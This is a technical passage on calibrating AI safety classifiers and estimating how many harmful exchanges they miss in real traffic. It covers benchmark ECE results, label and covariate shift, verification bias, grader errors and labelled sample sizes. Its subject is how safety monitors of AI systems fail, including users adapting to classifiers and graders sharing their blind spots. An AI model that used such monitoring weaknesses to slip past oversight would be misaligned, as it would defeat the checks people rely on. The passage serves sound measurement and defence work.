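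Hu chose *T* on half of his pooled benchmark items and tested it on the other half. ECE fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 for the general-purpose models. The contrast with Liu and colleagues' results suggests that the method works best when the labelled examples resemble the cases it will be used on.

A temperature fitted on a benchmark could badly distort an estimate of how many harmful exchanges a classifier misses in real traffic. In the earlier example of a million exchanges, 990,000 scored 0.0001, which implied that 99 of them were harmful. Applying *T* = 2 would raise each of those scores to about 0.0099 and the implied number of harmful exchanges to about 9,800.

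Contextual calibration needs no labels. The analyst gives the classifier an input with no content, such as a single space, and treats any preference for one answer as bias. The correction divides each answer's probability by the probability that answer received for the empty input. If the analyst then rescales the two results to sum to 1, the correction adds a constant to the log-odds of every score. Updating the intercept of a clinical model also adds a constant, but that constant comes from observed outcomes.

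WildGuard gives a single space a 99.5% probability of being safe. This is not necessarily bias, since an empty message is harmless, but contextual calibration corrects for it by multiplying WildGuard's odds of harm by 199, which turns a score of 0.01 into 0.67. WildGuard's average ECE on prompts rose from 14.4% to 24.1%. It fell almost to 0 on the two datasets with only harmful prompts but rose to 58.7% on OpenAI Moderation. The other five classifiers improved on prompts by 0.2 to 2.9 points, but seven of the nine got worse on responses.

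Liu and colleagues also tried batch calibration, which uses the average prediction over a batch of unlabelled cases in place of the prediction for an empty input. This would be a poor choice where harm is rare. If the average score were 0.001, the correction would turn a score of 0.001 into 0.5, even if the original scores were perfectly calibrated.

### Newer classifiers

*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) describes LLaDA-Guard, a classifier meant to reduce overconfidence by changing what the model predicts. LLaDA-Guard hides some of the words in a text and predicts them twice, once assuming the text is safe and once assuming it is unsafe. Its verdict is whichever assumption gives the better predictions, and its score is the difference between the two log-likelihoods. The formula assumes that safe and unsafe texts are equally common, so the scores would need correcting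 where harm is rarer.

They compared it with twelve other classifiers on seven benchmarks that they had kept out of its training. The table shows six of the thirteen classifiers. The F1 scores cover only the six benchmarks that contain harmful texts.

| Classifier | Average F1 | Average ECE | Lowest and highest ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 84.9% | 8.8% | 1.9%, 16.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 78.1% | 9.5% | 2.5%, 26.6% |
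| WildGuard 7B | 84.8% | 10.9% | 2.1%, 23.8% |
| NemoGuard 8B | 83.2% | 12.6% | 3.5%, 30.5% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 82.8% | 13.8% | 3.2%, 26.9% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 70.1% | 25.8% | 3.3%, 65.4% |

LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average ECE (0.0875 before rounding), but Llama Guard 3 came close. Lek and colleagues had the same trained model give an ordinary one-token verdict, which lowered its average F1 by about four points. They did not measure calibration in that comparison, so it is unclear how much of the low ECE comes from the new method.

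Qwen3Guard 8B was the best of the thirteen classifiers at ranking harmful texts above harmless ones, but it made far more errors with over 90% confidence than LLaDA-Guard did. When a classifier misses a harmful exchange with that much confidence, it gives the exchange a score below 0.1, so the exchange adds very little to the estimated number of misses.

*UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers on formats that many of them had not been trained on, such as records of AI agents using tools and cases judged against a policy written by the operator. Each of the six public classifiers had an ECE above 30% on at least one of three benchmarks, and Llama Guard 3 did on all three.

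The researchers' own classifier, UniGuard-0.6B, had expected calibration errors (ECEs) of 7.9%, 10.0% and 5.9%. They trained it on 1,000 cases, each presented in several forms, such as a prompt, a conversation and an agent's record. For each version, training compares the classifier's confidence with the average probability it gives the correct label on the other versions, and penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence. Without this penalty, the ECEs were 26.4%, 38.1% and 25.4%. Temperature scaling and contextual calibration gave average ECEs of 18.5% and 15.3%, compared with 7.9% for the full method. On ordinary prompts and responses, UniGuard's calibration was almost the same as that of Qwen3Guard-0.6B, the model it was built from.

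For that base model, Qwen3Guard-0.6B, Pham and colleagues report an ECE of 4.5% on OpenAI Moderation, while Lek and colleagues report 28.8%. Lek and colleagues used the classifier's "strict" mode, which treats controversial content as unsafe. Pham and colleagues say only that they mapped its labels to safe and unsafe, so a different treatment of "controversial" may explain much of the gap. An ECE for a classifier with three labels means little unless the tester states how they reduced those labels to two.

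Calibration on finished responses also does not carry over to partial ones. Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, measured how well classifiers predict from a response's first ten tokens whether it will become unsafe. They generated 16 continuations of each opening and used the share that a judge model classified as unsafe as the true risk. On one set of Qwen3-8B responses, Llama Guard 3 had an ECE of 42.0%, the best existing method 9.8%, and their own classifier, ProbGuard, 2.5%. ProbGuard had an advantage because it was trained on risks estimated in the same way. Still, a developer who stops responses partway needs to test calibration at the point where the system acts on the scores.

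### Why benchmark results do not give a production miss rate

Benchmarks contain a far larger share of harmful text than real traffic. In the prompt datasets that Liu and colleagues used, the harmful share ranged from 13% to 100%. *TWGuard* (2026), which presents a classifier for Taiwan, reports that 7.2% of its real-world data was unsafe, and the share in a general-purpose product could be much lower. Suppose 10 of the 100 benchmark texts scored 0.1 are harmful, so the score is calibrated there. If the ratio of harmless to harmful texts is a thousand times higher in real traffic, and the texts are otherwise similar, only about one in 9,000 texts with that score will be harmful.

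ECE is also a poor measure of calibration at the scores that matter most for misses, because it mostly reflects the most common scores. Liu and colleagues used bins that group every score below about 0.07 with every score above about 0.93, so errors at the two ends could cancel. The benchmarks also have too few cases to measure errors among the lowest scores. Even if all 2,853 ToxicChat prompts had very low scores, a harm rate of 0.0001 would mean about 0.3 harmful prompts, and a rate of 0.001 would mean about 3.

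LLaDA-Guard's average ECE of 8.75% is nearly a hundred times the 0.09-percentage-point error that tripled the miss rate in the earlier example. Its ECE might be much lower in real traffic, where most exchanges are easy to recognise as harmless, but a benchmark cannot show whether it would be low enough.

A low ECE does not even imply a low miss rate on the benchmark itself. Hu tested general-purpose models and dedicated classifiers on benchmarks in which about half the texts were harmful:

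| Model | ECE | Miss rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 7B | 7.6% | 16.7% | 18.7% |
| WildGuard 7B | 9.2% | 10.9% | 13.1% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 12.7% | 54.1% | 9.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 15.5% | 34.5% | 4.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16.8% | 7.5% | 27.2% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 17.8% | 50.2% | 3.8% |

OLMo had a lower ECE than Gemma but missed about seven times as large a share of the harmful texts. Hu also calculated ECE separately by true label, and OLMo's was 31.0% on harmful texts and 6.3% on harmless ones. This split shows where a model's errors are, but it does not measure calibration in the usual sense, because even when scores are perfectly calibrated, every harmful text scored 0.2 counts as a wrong verdict given with 80% confidence.

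Labels are a further obstacle because each benchmark follows its own policy. According to The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models*, Shieldstral's developers concluded that public safety datasets group risks too differently to share one set of categories. Judges can also disagree about the same text. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-5 classified as unsafe 41% of the responses labelled safe in one dataset.

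Such disagreements can greatly change a miss rate. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents another classifier, attributes 77% of its apparent misses to harmless prompts that the benchmarks had labelled harmful. If a classifier missed 100 of 1,000 prompts labelled harmful, and 77 of those 100 were harmless, its miss rate would be 23 out of 923, or 2.5%, instead of 10%. But a review that covers only disagreements cannot find harmful prompts that both the benchmark and the classifier labelled safe, so the resulting miss rate can be too low.

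Developers could avoid these problems by labelling their own traffic, but privacy rules may prevent people from reading it. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) proposes using a second model to predict whether each of a classifier's verdicts is correct. The paper tests this on 13 datasets, each time using labelled examples only from the other datasets. Given ten such examples, GPT-5.4 judged 84% of Granite Guardian's verdicts correctly and caught 72% of the classifier's errors. Assuming that every verdict was right would have been correct 58% of the time. Some versions of the method produce probabilities, which could be added up to estimate an overall error rate, but Faulkner and colleagues warn that systematic errors in those probabilities would bias the total. Developers would then also need to test the second model's calibration, using labels from their own traffic.

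## Changes in traffic and errors in labels after deployment

Developers test calibration on past exchanges and then make claims about later ones. If the traffic changes in between, scores that matched the frequency of harm may stop matching it. New labels can reveal the problem, but only if reviewers look at the right exchanges and judge them accurately.

### Three kinds of change

Kivimäki and colleagues distinguish three ways in which new data can differ from test data:

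| Change | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of exchanges | The probability that a given exchange is harmful |
| Label shift | The prevalence of harm | What harmful exchanges look like, and what harmless ones look like |
| Concept shift | The probability that a given exchange is harmful | The mix of exchanges |

Launching a chatbot in schools would cause covariate shift, because more of the exchanges would be about homework. Label shift would occur if twice as many people began making the same kinds of harmful requests. Concept shift would occur if the developer broadened its definition of harm, so that some exchanges that used to count as harmless would count as harmful.

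Concept shift breaks calibration, and a developer cannot detect it from unlabelled traffic because the exchanges and their scores look the same as before. Users who adapt to a classifier change the relation between score and harm, so earlier calibration may not hold for their exchanges. Label shift also breaks calibration, but the developer can correct for it with a formula if they know the new prevalence of harm.

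Covariate shift preserves calibration only in some cases. The rain forecasts for two regions were calibrated overall, but not after more of the days came from the South. Similarly, if chemistry questions scored 0.1 are harmful more often than coding questions with that score, the score stops matching the frequency of harm when chemistry questions become more common. Wu and Resnick (2024) make the same point in general terms in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*. Scores stay calibrated under covariate shift if all exchanges with the same score are equally likely to be harmful. Scores that are calibrated within every topic, language and product also stay calibrated when only the sizes of these groups change, which is another reason to test each group separately.

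Real traffic can change in all three ways at once. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026), which studies a related kind of guarantee, recommends stating the assumed type of change before relying on old calibration data. If the change could be of any type, unlabelled traffic can show that the inputs are different but not how the errors have changed, so the developer needs new labels from the target population. Recent data also helps. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast how often OpenAI's models would misbehave. Their forecasts were off by a factor of 1.75 on average when based on recent traffic, compared with 2.44 when based on the older WildChat conversations.

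### Correcting scores for a new prevalence

The correction for label shift follows from Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds (the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm). For exchanges with score *s*,

odds of harm at *s* = [P(*s* | harmful) / P(*s* | harmless)] × [prevalence / (1 − prevalence)].

The first bracket compares how often harmful and harmless exchanges receive the score. Under label shift it stays the same, so only the second bracket changes:

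new odds = old odds × (new prevalence odds / old prevalence odds).

Suppose a classifier is calibrated on a test set that is half harmful, but only 0.1% of real traffic is harmful. On the test set, an input that scores 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1 of being harmful. In real traffic, the overall odds that an input is harmful fall from 1 to 1/999, so an input with the same score has odds of 9/999, or a probability of about 0.9%.

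| Score, calibrated at 50% prevalence | Probability of harm at 0.1% prevalence |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.011% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 9.0% |
| 0.999 | 50% |

The correction subtracts the same constant from every score on the log-odds scale, as clinical researchers do when they update a model's intercept, so the order of the scores does not change. If the system keeps flagging the same exchanges, the miss rate and false-positive rate also stay the same. Under pure label shift, therefore, a miss rate measured on a half-harmful test set applies to real traffic, and only precision and other rates that depend on prevalence need correcting.

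The difficulty is the assumption, called label shift, that the proportion of harmful exchanges changes while the exchanges within each class look the same as before. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) notes that this always holds when an analyst changes the prevalence by reweighting the same data by class. It also notes that the assumption makes no sense in weather forecasting, where today's atmospheric conditions lead to tomorrow's rain, so a wetter season reflects a change in those conditions, not just in the proportion of rainy days. For a safety classifier, the assumption is reasonable if the developer built the test set by oversampling harmful exchanges at random from real traffic. It is doubtful if researchers wrote the harmful examples or chose harmless ones that were unusually easy or hard.

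The developer also needs to know the new prevalence. Some methods estimate it from a classifier's outputs on unlabelled data. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) explains that developers can use the resulting ratio of new to old prevalence either to correct the scores or to reweight the data for retraining. An error in the estimated prevalence makes low corrected scores wrong by almost the same proportion. If the true prevalence is 0.2% and the developer assumes 0.1%, the corrected scores below the threshold will be about half what they should be, and so will the estimated number of misses.

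### Calibrate-Extrapolate

Wu and Resnick studied how to estimate prevalence with a classifier that somebody else trained. In the calibration phase of their method, the analyst scores every item in a base dataset, has people label a sample, and fits a calibration curve. The curve and the number of items at each score together show how scores and labels are related across the whole base dataset. In the extrapolation phase, the analyst scores a new dataset, collects no labels for it, and assumes that one property of the base dataset still holds. There are two options:

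- **Stable calibration curve.** An item with a given score is as likely to be positive as before. The analyst converts each new score with the old curve and adds up the probabilities.
- **Stable class-conditional densities.** Positive items have the same spread of scores as before, and so do negative ones, which is what label shift implies. The analyst looks for the mixture of the two spreads that best matches the new scores.

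The better choice depends partly on whether the label causes the text or the reverse. A reviewer's opinion of a product shapes the review, so the label (recommends or does not) causes the text, which favours stable densities. Whether other customers find the review helpful depends on what it says, so in that case the text causes the label. That favours a stable curve, although Wu and Resnick stress that it does not guarantee one, because the mix of texts at each score can change.

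To see what happens when the assumption is wrong, they simulated base and new datasets of 20,000 items each, with up to 2,000 labels from the base dataset. They did this for a strong classifier, which separated the classes well, and for a weak one.

| What really stayed stable | Classifier | Base prevalence | New prevalence | Estimate assuming stable curve | Estimate assuming stable densities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
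| Densities | Strong | 20.0% | 60.0% | 52.6% | 60.2% |
| Densities | Weak | 20.0% | 60.0% | 23.9% | 60.5% |
| Curve | Strong | 23.1% | 59.7% | 58.2% | 63.1% |
| Curve | Weak | 31.2% | 33.4% | 33.3% | 98.0% |

Even the weak classifier gave good estimates under the right assumption, but under the wrong one its estimates were off by 36 to 65 percentage points and the strong classifier's by 3 to 7. The confidence intervals did not reflect these errors. In the second row, the interval for the estimate of 23.9% ran from 22.6% to 25.7%, although the true prevalence was 60%.

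The two assumptions err in opposite directions. Assuming a stable curve dampens changes, because the estimate cannot go above the highest probability on the curve or below the lowest. A developer who makes this assumption when harmful requests are surging will therefore tend to underestimate the surge. Assuming stable densities amplifies changes and can push an estimate to 0% or 100%.

Wu and Resnick then estimated the share of comments on news stories that readers would find toxic on three platforms during 2022. They scored the comments with Perspective API, a public toxicity classifier, and calibrated the scores using about 1,150 comments per platform from August 2021, each labelled by five crowdworkers. The estimates were 12.9% for YouTube, 9.4% for Twitter/X and 7.8% for Reddit. Adding up the raw scores gave much higher figures, because Perspective's scores were too high on all three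 platforms. The calibration curves also differed somewhat between platforms, and a comment scored 0.5 was more likely to be toxic on YouTube than on the other two.

The choice of assumption mattered far more than sampling error. In late 2022, Twitter/X was more toxic than Reddit if the calibration curve was stable, but less toxic if the densities were stable.

An unannounced change to Perspective in May 2022, which gave many comments much lower scores, provided a further test. Wu and Resnick fitted a second curve for the new version, using the same labelled comments. The estimates that assumed a stable curve changed only slightly, while those that assumed stable densities fell sharply. A real and lasting drop in toxicity at that moment is unlikely, so Wu and Resnick take this as evidence for the stable curve. More generally, they recommend applying both methods to two independent classifiers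 and preferring the assumption under which the two classifiers' estimates agree. Labelling a second sample from the new data is a more direct test.

Developers of safety classifiers can run both checks, and re-scoring old labelled exchanges after an update takes little effort. But toxic comments made up about a tenth of the data in this study. Where harm is a hundred times rarer, the density-based method has to detect the tiny contribution of harmful exchanges to the overall distribution of scores, and a slight change in the scores of harmless exchanges could hide that contribution or be mistaken for it.

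### Recent tests of estimates under shift

*Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest that applies the stable-curve assumption on a large scale but keeps refreshing the curve. The system sorts content into bands by a model's score, and a language model labels a recurring sample from the whole platform. These labels give the share of each band that belongs to a category, such as AI-generated images. To estimate prevalence for the users in an experiment, the system multiplies each band's share by the proportion of their views in that band and adds the results.

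Xu and colleagues compared these estimates with direct labelling in roughly 300 audits, and the 95% interval from the scores contained the direct estimate in 92% of them. That is good agreement, especially since the direct estimates also have sampling error. But the labels for both came from the same kind of language-model grader, so the audits could not reveal the grader's mistakes.

One audit resembles a change of threshold on a safety classifier. In an experiment, Pinterest removed content that scored above a cutoff, separately for two categories:

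| Category | Prevalence before (labels) | After (labels) | Before (scores) | After (scores) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.61% | 2.91% | 3.81% | 2.78% |
| Second | 1.32% | 1.01% | 1.36% | 0.87% |

The scores overstated the filter's effect by about half in both categories and understated how much of the content remained. Xu and colleagues write that all the score-based estimates fell within the 95% intervals from direct labelling, but the last one, 0.87%, lies just below its interval of 0.91% to 1.11%. Chance may explain part of the gap, but a developer who uses scores to predict what a new threshold will let through should check the prediction against labels collected after the change.

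Flühmann and colleagues tested covariate shift by adding white bars to chest x-rays. In 80% of the training images the bars matched the diagnosis, so the model learned to rely on them. The researchers then made test sets in which the share of matching bars ranged from 0% to 100%. As the match became rarer, the model's performance fell. The label-free estimates of its performance fell less, so they were too optimistic for the images on which the model did worst.

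In the experiment that changed only the prevalence, the model's true recall stayed constant, as label shift implies. The simplest methods, which take recall from the original labelled images and adjust it directly, estimated recall best. Methods that first estimated the four cells of the confusion matrix did worse because their recall estimates changed with the prevalence.

### Why reviewing flagged exchanges does not reveal misses

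Many developers already review what their classifier flags, but estimates of the whole system's error rates based only on these labels suffer from verification bias, because which items get reviewed depends on the classifier's output. Walter's *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity* describes the same problem in medicine, where doctors usually confirm a diagnosis only for people with at least one positive test.

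Classifier A, from the first example in this reference, flagged 2,000 of a million exchanges, and 800 of those flagged were harmful. Reviewing all the flags would show a precision of 40%. The review would show the same precision if the classifier had missed 7,200 harmful exchanges instead of 200, which would make the miss rate 90% instead of 20%.

A random sample of unflagged exchanges supplies the missing information, provided the analyst weights it correctly. Suppose reviewers label all 2,000 flagged exchanges and a random 1% of the 998,000 unflagged ones. On average they will find two harmful exchanges in that sample. Each exchange in it stands for 100 in the traffic:

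| | All reviewed exchanges counted equally | Unflagged exchanges counted 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and flagged | 800 | 800 |
| Harmful and not flagged | 2 | 200 |
| Miss rate | 0.25% | 20% |
| False-positive rate | 10.7% | 0.12% |

Without the weights, the classifier appears to miss almost nothing and to flag a tenth of harmless traffic, and both impressions are wrong. (A real sample of this size could easily contain no harmful exchange at all, so a usable one has to be much larger.)

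The sample can give some exchanges a higher chance of selection than others. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest selects content for labelling. High-scoring and widely seen items are more likely to be selected, but every item has some chance, including those without a score. The analysis then weights each item by the inverse of its chance of selection. For three policy areas, using the scores raised the share of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11.

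This approach can work even with bad scores. In a simulation, Dobi and colleagues made the scores much worse at separating violating items from others. The prevalence estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value on average, though its interval became 63% wider. However, sampling should not favour high scores too strongly. When Dobi and colleagues sampled items using the fourth power of the score, the interval became 2.9 times as wide as with the score itself, because the few violating items with low scores received enormous weights in the estimate. A claim about misses depends on low-scoring harmful exchanges, so a developer should be especially careful not to undersample them.

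### Errors in the reference labels

Reviewers make mistakes and disagree with one another. Dobi and colleagues compared reviewers' labels with experts' labels in two policy areas. In the first, a majority vote of three trained reviewers caught 3.3 percentage points more of the violating content than a single reviewer, with a false-positive rate 1.9 points lower. When language models did the labelling, the choice of model mattered even more. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 4 points more than the single reviewer, and Claude Opus 4.6 caught 14 points less.

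Two numbers describe the errors of a grader, whether a person or a model. Sensitivity is the share of harmful exchanges that it labels harmful, and specificity is the share of harmless exchanges that it labels harmless. The share of exchanges that the grader labels harmful, called the apparent prevalence, follows the same identity as a classifier's flag rate:

apparent prevalence = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence).

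Rogan and Gladen, in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gave the adjustment. Solving the equation for prevalence gives

prevalence = (apparent prevalence + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same estimator for language models that grade other models' answers.

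If a grader with 80% sensitivity and 99.97% specificity labels 0.0466% of exchanges harmful, the corrected prevalence is (0.000466 + 0.9997 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.9997 − 1) = 0.000166 / 0.7997, or about 0.021%. In a million exchanges, the grader labels 466 harmful, but about 300 of those labels are false. The other 166 are 80% of the harmful exchanges, so about 208 exchanges are harmful in total.

Very small changes in specificity alter this result completely:

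| Specificity | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.058% |
| 99.99% | 0.046% |
| 99.98% | 0.033% |
| 99.97% | 0.021% |
| 99.96% | 0.008% |
| 99.95% | −0.004% |

The last value is impossible. Ausvet's *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, an online calculator for animal-health surveys, states that a negative prevalence estimate means the assumed sensitivity and specificity do not fit the data. Sensitivity matters much less here, since raising it from 70% to 90% would lower the corrected prevalence only from 0.024% to 0.018%.

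Few developers could tell these specificities apart. If experts check the grader on 10,000 harmless exchanges and find three false positives, the estimated specificity is 99.97%, but the 95% interval runs from about 99.91% to 99.99%. The corrected prevalence could then be anything from 0 to about 0.05%.

When harm is common, the correction is usually safe to apply and often unnecessary. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of security flaws in add-ons for AI agents, used a detector with a sensitivity of 82.5% and a specificity of 94.2%. The correction raised the estimated share of vulnerable add-ons only from 26.1% to 26.5%. If 0.1% of the add-ons had been vulnerable, the same detector would have flagged 5.9% of them all, and nearly all of those flags would have been false.

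Dobi and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty of the corrected estimate:

variance ≈ [variance of apparent prevalence + prevalence² × variance of sensitivity + (1 − prevalence)² × variance of specificity] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)².

When harm is rare, prevalence² is tiny and (1 − prevalence)² is close to 1, so almost all of the standard error comes from uncertainty about the grader's specificity. Suppose the grader labels a million exchanges, and experts check it on 100 harmful and 10,000 harmless ones. The standard error is about 0.022 percentage points, slightly larger than the estimate of 0.021%. Pinterest therefore applies the correction only when the grader's false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence.

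### How label errors distort the miss rate

Label errors can affect an estimated miss rate even more than an estimated prevalence, because nearly all the grader's false positives fall among the unflagged exchanges, where they are counted as misses. If the same grader labelled all of classifier A's traffic, it would find 160 of the 200 real misses and wrongly label about 299 harmless unflagged exchanges as harmful, for a total of 459 apparent misses. It would also label about 640 of the flagged exchanges harmful. The apparent miss rate would therefore be 459 ÷ 1,099 = 42%, about twice the true rate of 20%.

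The analyst can correct the flagged and unflagged groups separately, but the grader may have different error rates in each. Harmless exchanges that a classifier flags tend to look more like harmful ones, so a grader will probably mislabel a larger share of them. Dobi and colleagues recommend estimating the grader's errors on a subsample drawn in the same way as the main sample, because test cases chosen for convenience can give the wrong rates.

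Blind spots shared by the grader and the classifier, by contrast, make the miss rate look too low. If the grader recognised 80% of the harmful exchanges that the classifier caught, but only 20% of those it missed, it would find 640 of the 800 catches and 40 of the 200 misses. Even with no false positives, the apparent miss rate would be about 6% instead of 20%. This is a particular risk when the classifier and the grader are similar language models, or when developers trained one on the other's labels.

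False positives are easier to deal with because, where harm is rare, experts can check every exchange that the grader labelled harmful (466 out of a million in the earlier example). The grader's specificity then no longer matters. But nobody has checked the exchanges it labelled harmless, so verification bias recurs, this time in the evaluation of the grader, and the count of confirmed harmful exchanges is only a minimum. To estimate the grader's sensitivity, experts still have to find harmful exchanges without relying on its labels.

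### Reusing a grader's error rates

Developers may want to measure a grader's errors once and apply the correction to later traffic or new models. Fiedler (2026) shows how this can fail in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that does no better than chance. A weak grader has a J near 0, so dividing by J magnifies any error in the assumed rates.

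Fiedler used two language models to grade two other models' answers to exam questions. On biology questions, one grader had a J of 0.09 for the first model's answers and 0.38 for the second's. In one such comparison, applying the same error rates to both models gave a confident result in favour of the wrong one. A developer who compares two versions of a safety classifier should check whether the grader is equally accurate on the exchanges that each version lets through.

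Fiedler found a method called PPI++ more dependable. It starts with the harm rate in a sample labelled by people, then adjusts it by a multiple of the difference between the rate at which the grader flags harm in all the data and the rate at which it does so in that sample. PPI++ never divides by J, and in his simulations its intervals contained the true harm rate about as often as they should, even with poor graders. However, it generally needs human labels for each population or model.

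Where the correction does seem justified, its interval should include the uncertainty in the grader's error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares reviews of scientific papers, does this by simulation. The grader recognised 61 of 70 positive cases and 91 of 94 negative ones. In each of 10,000 rounds, the analysis resamples the papers, draws a new sensitivity and specificity around those figures, and recalculates the corrected prevalence. The study acknowledges that it applied the error rates to comparisons between human reviewers, although the cases used to measure those rates included no such comparisons. This kind of simulation fails if the grader made no false positives on the test cases, because every round then assumes a specificity of 100%, however few cases there were.

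If a grader misses most defects, finding none is weak evidence of safety. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language model that checked the conversations of AI agents handling transactions. It recognised only about a fifth of the known types of defect, and on one set of conversations it reported none. A near-zero rate from such a grader can still put an upper limit on the true rate if the grader's sensitivity is known and applies to the traffic in question, so the paper's conclusion that such a rate is uninformative is too strong. With no detections in 1,000 exchanges, the apparent prevalence is probably below 0.3%, so with a sensitivity of 20% the true prevalence is probably below 1.5%. But if the grader cannot recognise some type of harm, its sensitivity for that type is 0, and no number of exchanges will set a limit on how common that harm is.

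## How many labelled cases are needed

A developer can use labels to test whether a classifier's scores are calibrated. If they are, the developer can use the scores to estimate error rates at any threshold. The developer can also measure an error rate directly by comparing labels with the system's flags. This works even when the scores are badly calibrated, but the result applies only to the threshold and traffic tested. For both tasks, how precise the result is depends mainly on the number of harmful exchanges in the sample, and much less on the sample's total size.

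If a random sample contains about 100 harmful exchanges, repeating the sampling would change that number by about √100 = 10, or 10%. This is true whether the sample has 10,000 exchanges or a million. With 25 harmful exchanges the typical error is 20%, and with 400 it is 5%. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many harmful exchanges, and at a prevalence of 0.1% each of them takes about a thousand labels to find. (All the numbers in this section assume that the reference labels are correct.)

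### Labels for testing calibration

Clinical researchers state sample size requirements as a number of events, meaning patients who have the outcome. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, used the records of over two million British patients and six published models that predict heart disease or diabetes. They drew 10,000 samples at each of twelve sizes, from 5 events to 1,000, and compared the results with those from the full data. They recommend at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more, but for one model even samples with 1,000 events were too small to show fully how far off its high predictions were. They also found a published study that had tested a model on data with a single event and reported perfect ranking, with a 95% interval of 1.00 to 1.00.

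Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of clinical prediction models*, found that 100 or 200 events are often too few to measure calibration. They simulated tests of a model that diagnoses deep vein thrombosis, where an event is a patient who has the condition. With 100 events, the 95% interval for the calibration slope was 0.46 wide on average, so a perfectly calibrated model might have an estimated slope anywhere from about 0.8 to 1.2. Narrowing the interval to 0.2 took 2,430 patients, including 531 events. In a second population, where 13% of patients had thrombosis instead of 22%, the same precision took more patients (3,156) but fewer events (400).

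Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, recommend calculating a sample size for each model instead of relying on a fixed number of events. Their example is a model that predicts which patients in hospital with COVID-19 will deteriorate. They simulated outcomes that matched its predictions exactly, drew a calibration curve for each simulated study, and looked at how much the curves varied:

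| Patients | Events | Typical spread of the curves |
|---|---|---|
| 233 | 100 | 20 to 25 percentage points |
| 466 | 200 | 15 to 20 |
| 949 | 408 | 5 to 15 |
| 2,137 | 918 | 5 to 10 |

They chose 949 patients because more than doubling the sample would have narrowed the spread only slightly. They say the curve should at least be precise around the thresholds that doctors use. Their printed Stata command sets the interval width for the observed-to-expected ratio to 0.12, but it needs to be 0.22, as given in the text. With 0.12, that ratio alone would require about 1,400 patients.

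That minimum isn't enough for estimating misses, which depend on scores far below the threshold. In the million-exchange example, an error of 0.09 percentage points at the lowest score tripled the miss rate, so even the last row of the table would be much too imprecise at that score. Developers do have one advantage over clinical researchers, because they can read the spread of predictions in the new population from the system's logs. Riley, Snell and colleagues describe that spread as perhaps the hardest input to specify.

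Pavlou, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models*, give formulas that replace simulation. For a well-calibrated model, the standard error of the calibration intercept is

standard error = 1 / √(*n* × average of *s*(1 − *s*)),

where *n* is the number of labelled cases and *s* is the score. When scores are close to 0, *s*(1 − *s*) is almost the same as *s*, so the quantity under the root is the expected number of harmful exchanges. The standard error is then about 1/√(harmful exchanges).

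Suppose a developer wants a standard error of 0.1, which would estimate the observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio to within about 20% with 95% confidence. Below the threshold, the labelled sample must contain about 100 harmful exchanges. The million-exchange example has 189 harmful exchanges among 999,000 unflagged ones, so the developer would have to label about 529,000 unflagged exchanges. Above the threshold, where every exchange scores 0.8, *s*(1 − *s*) is 0.16, so 625 labels are enough.

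Pavlou and colleagues also give a short formula for the slope, but it is less suitable for safety classifiers. It understated the number of events needed by up to 40% for models that ranked a random event above a random non-event 90% of the time, and a good safety classifier may do better than that. For such models, they recommend a version that uses numerical integration.

### No misses in 299 harmful exchanges

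Direct measurement takes the fewest labels when the classifier misses nothing in the sample. If its true miss rate is *m*, the probability that it catches all of *n* randomly chosen harmful exchanges is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below *m*, the developer needs this probability to be at most 5%:

(1 − *m*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − *m*).

For *m* = 1%, this gives 298.1, so 299 harmful exchanges without a miss are enough. A quick approximation is 3 divided by the miss rate.

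| Claim, with 95% confidence | Harmful exchanges needed, with no misses | Random exchanges that contain this many on average, at 0.1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate below 10% | 29 | 29,000 |
| Miss rate below 5% | 59 | 59,000 |
| Miss rate below 1% | 299 | 299,000 |
| Miss rate below 0.1% | 2,995 | 2,995,000 |

The last column gives averages, so a sample of 299,000 exchanges has only about an even chance of containing the 299 harmful ones needed. To be 95% sure of getting that many, the developer would need to label about 330,000.

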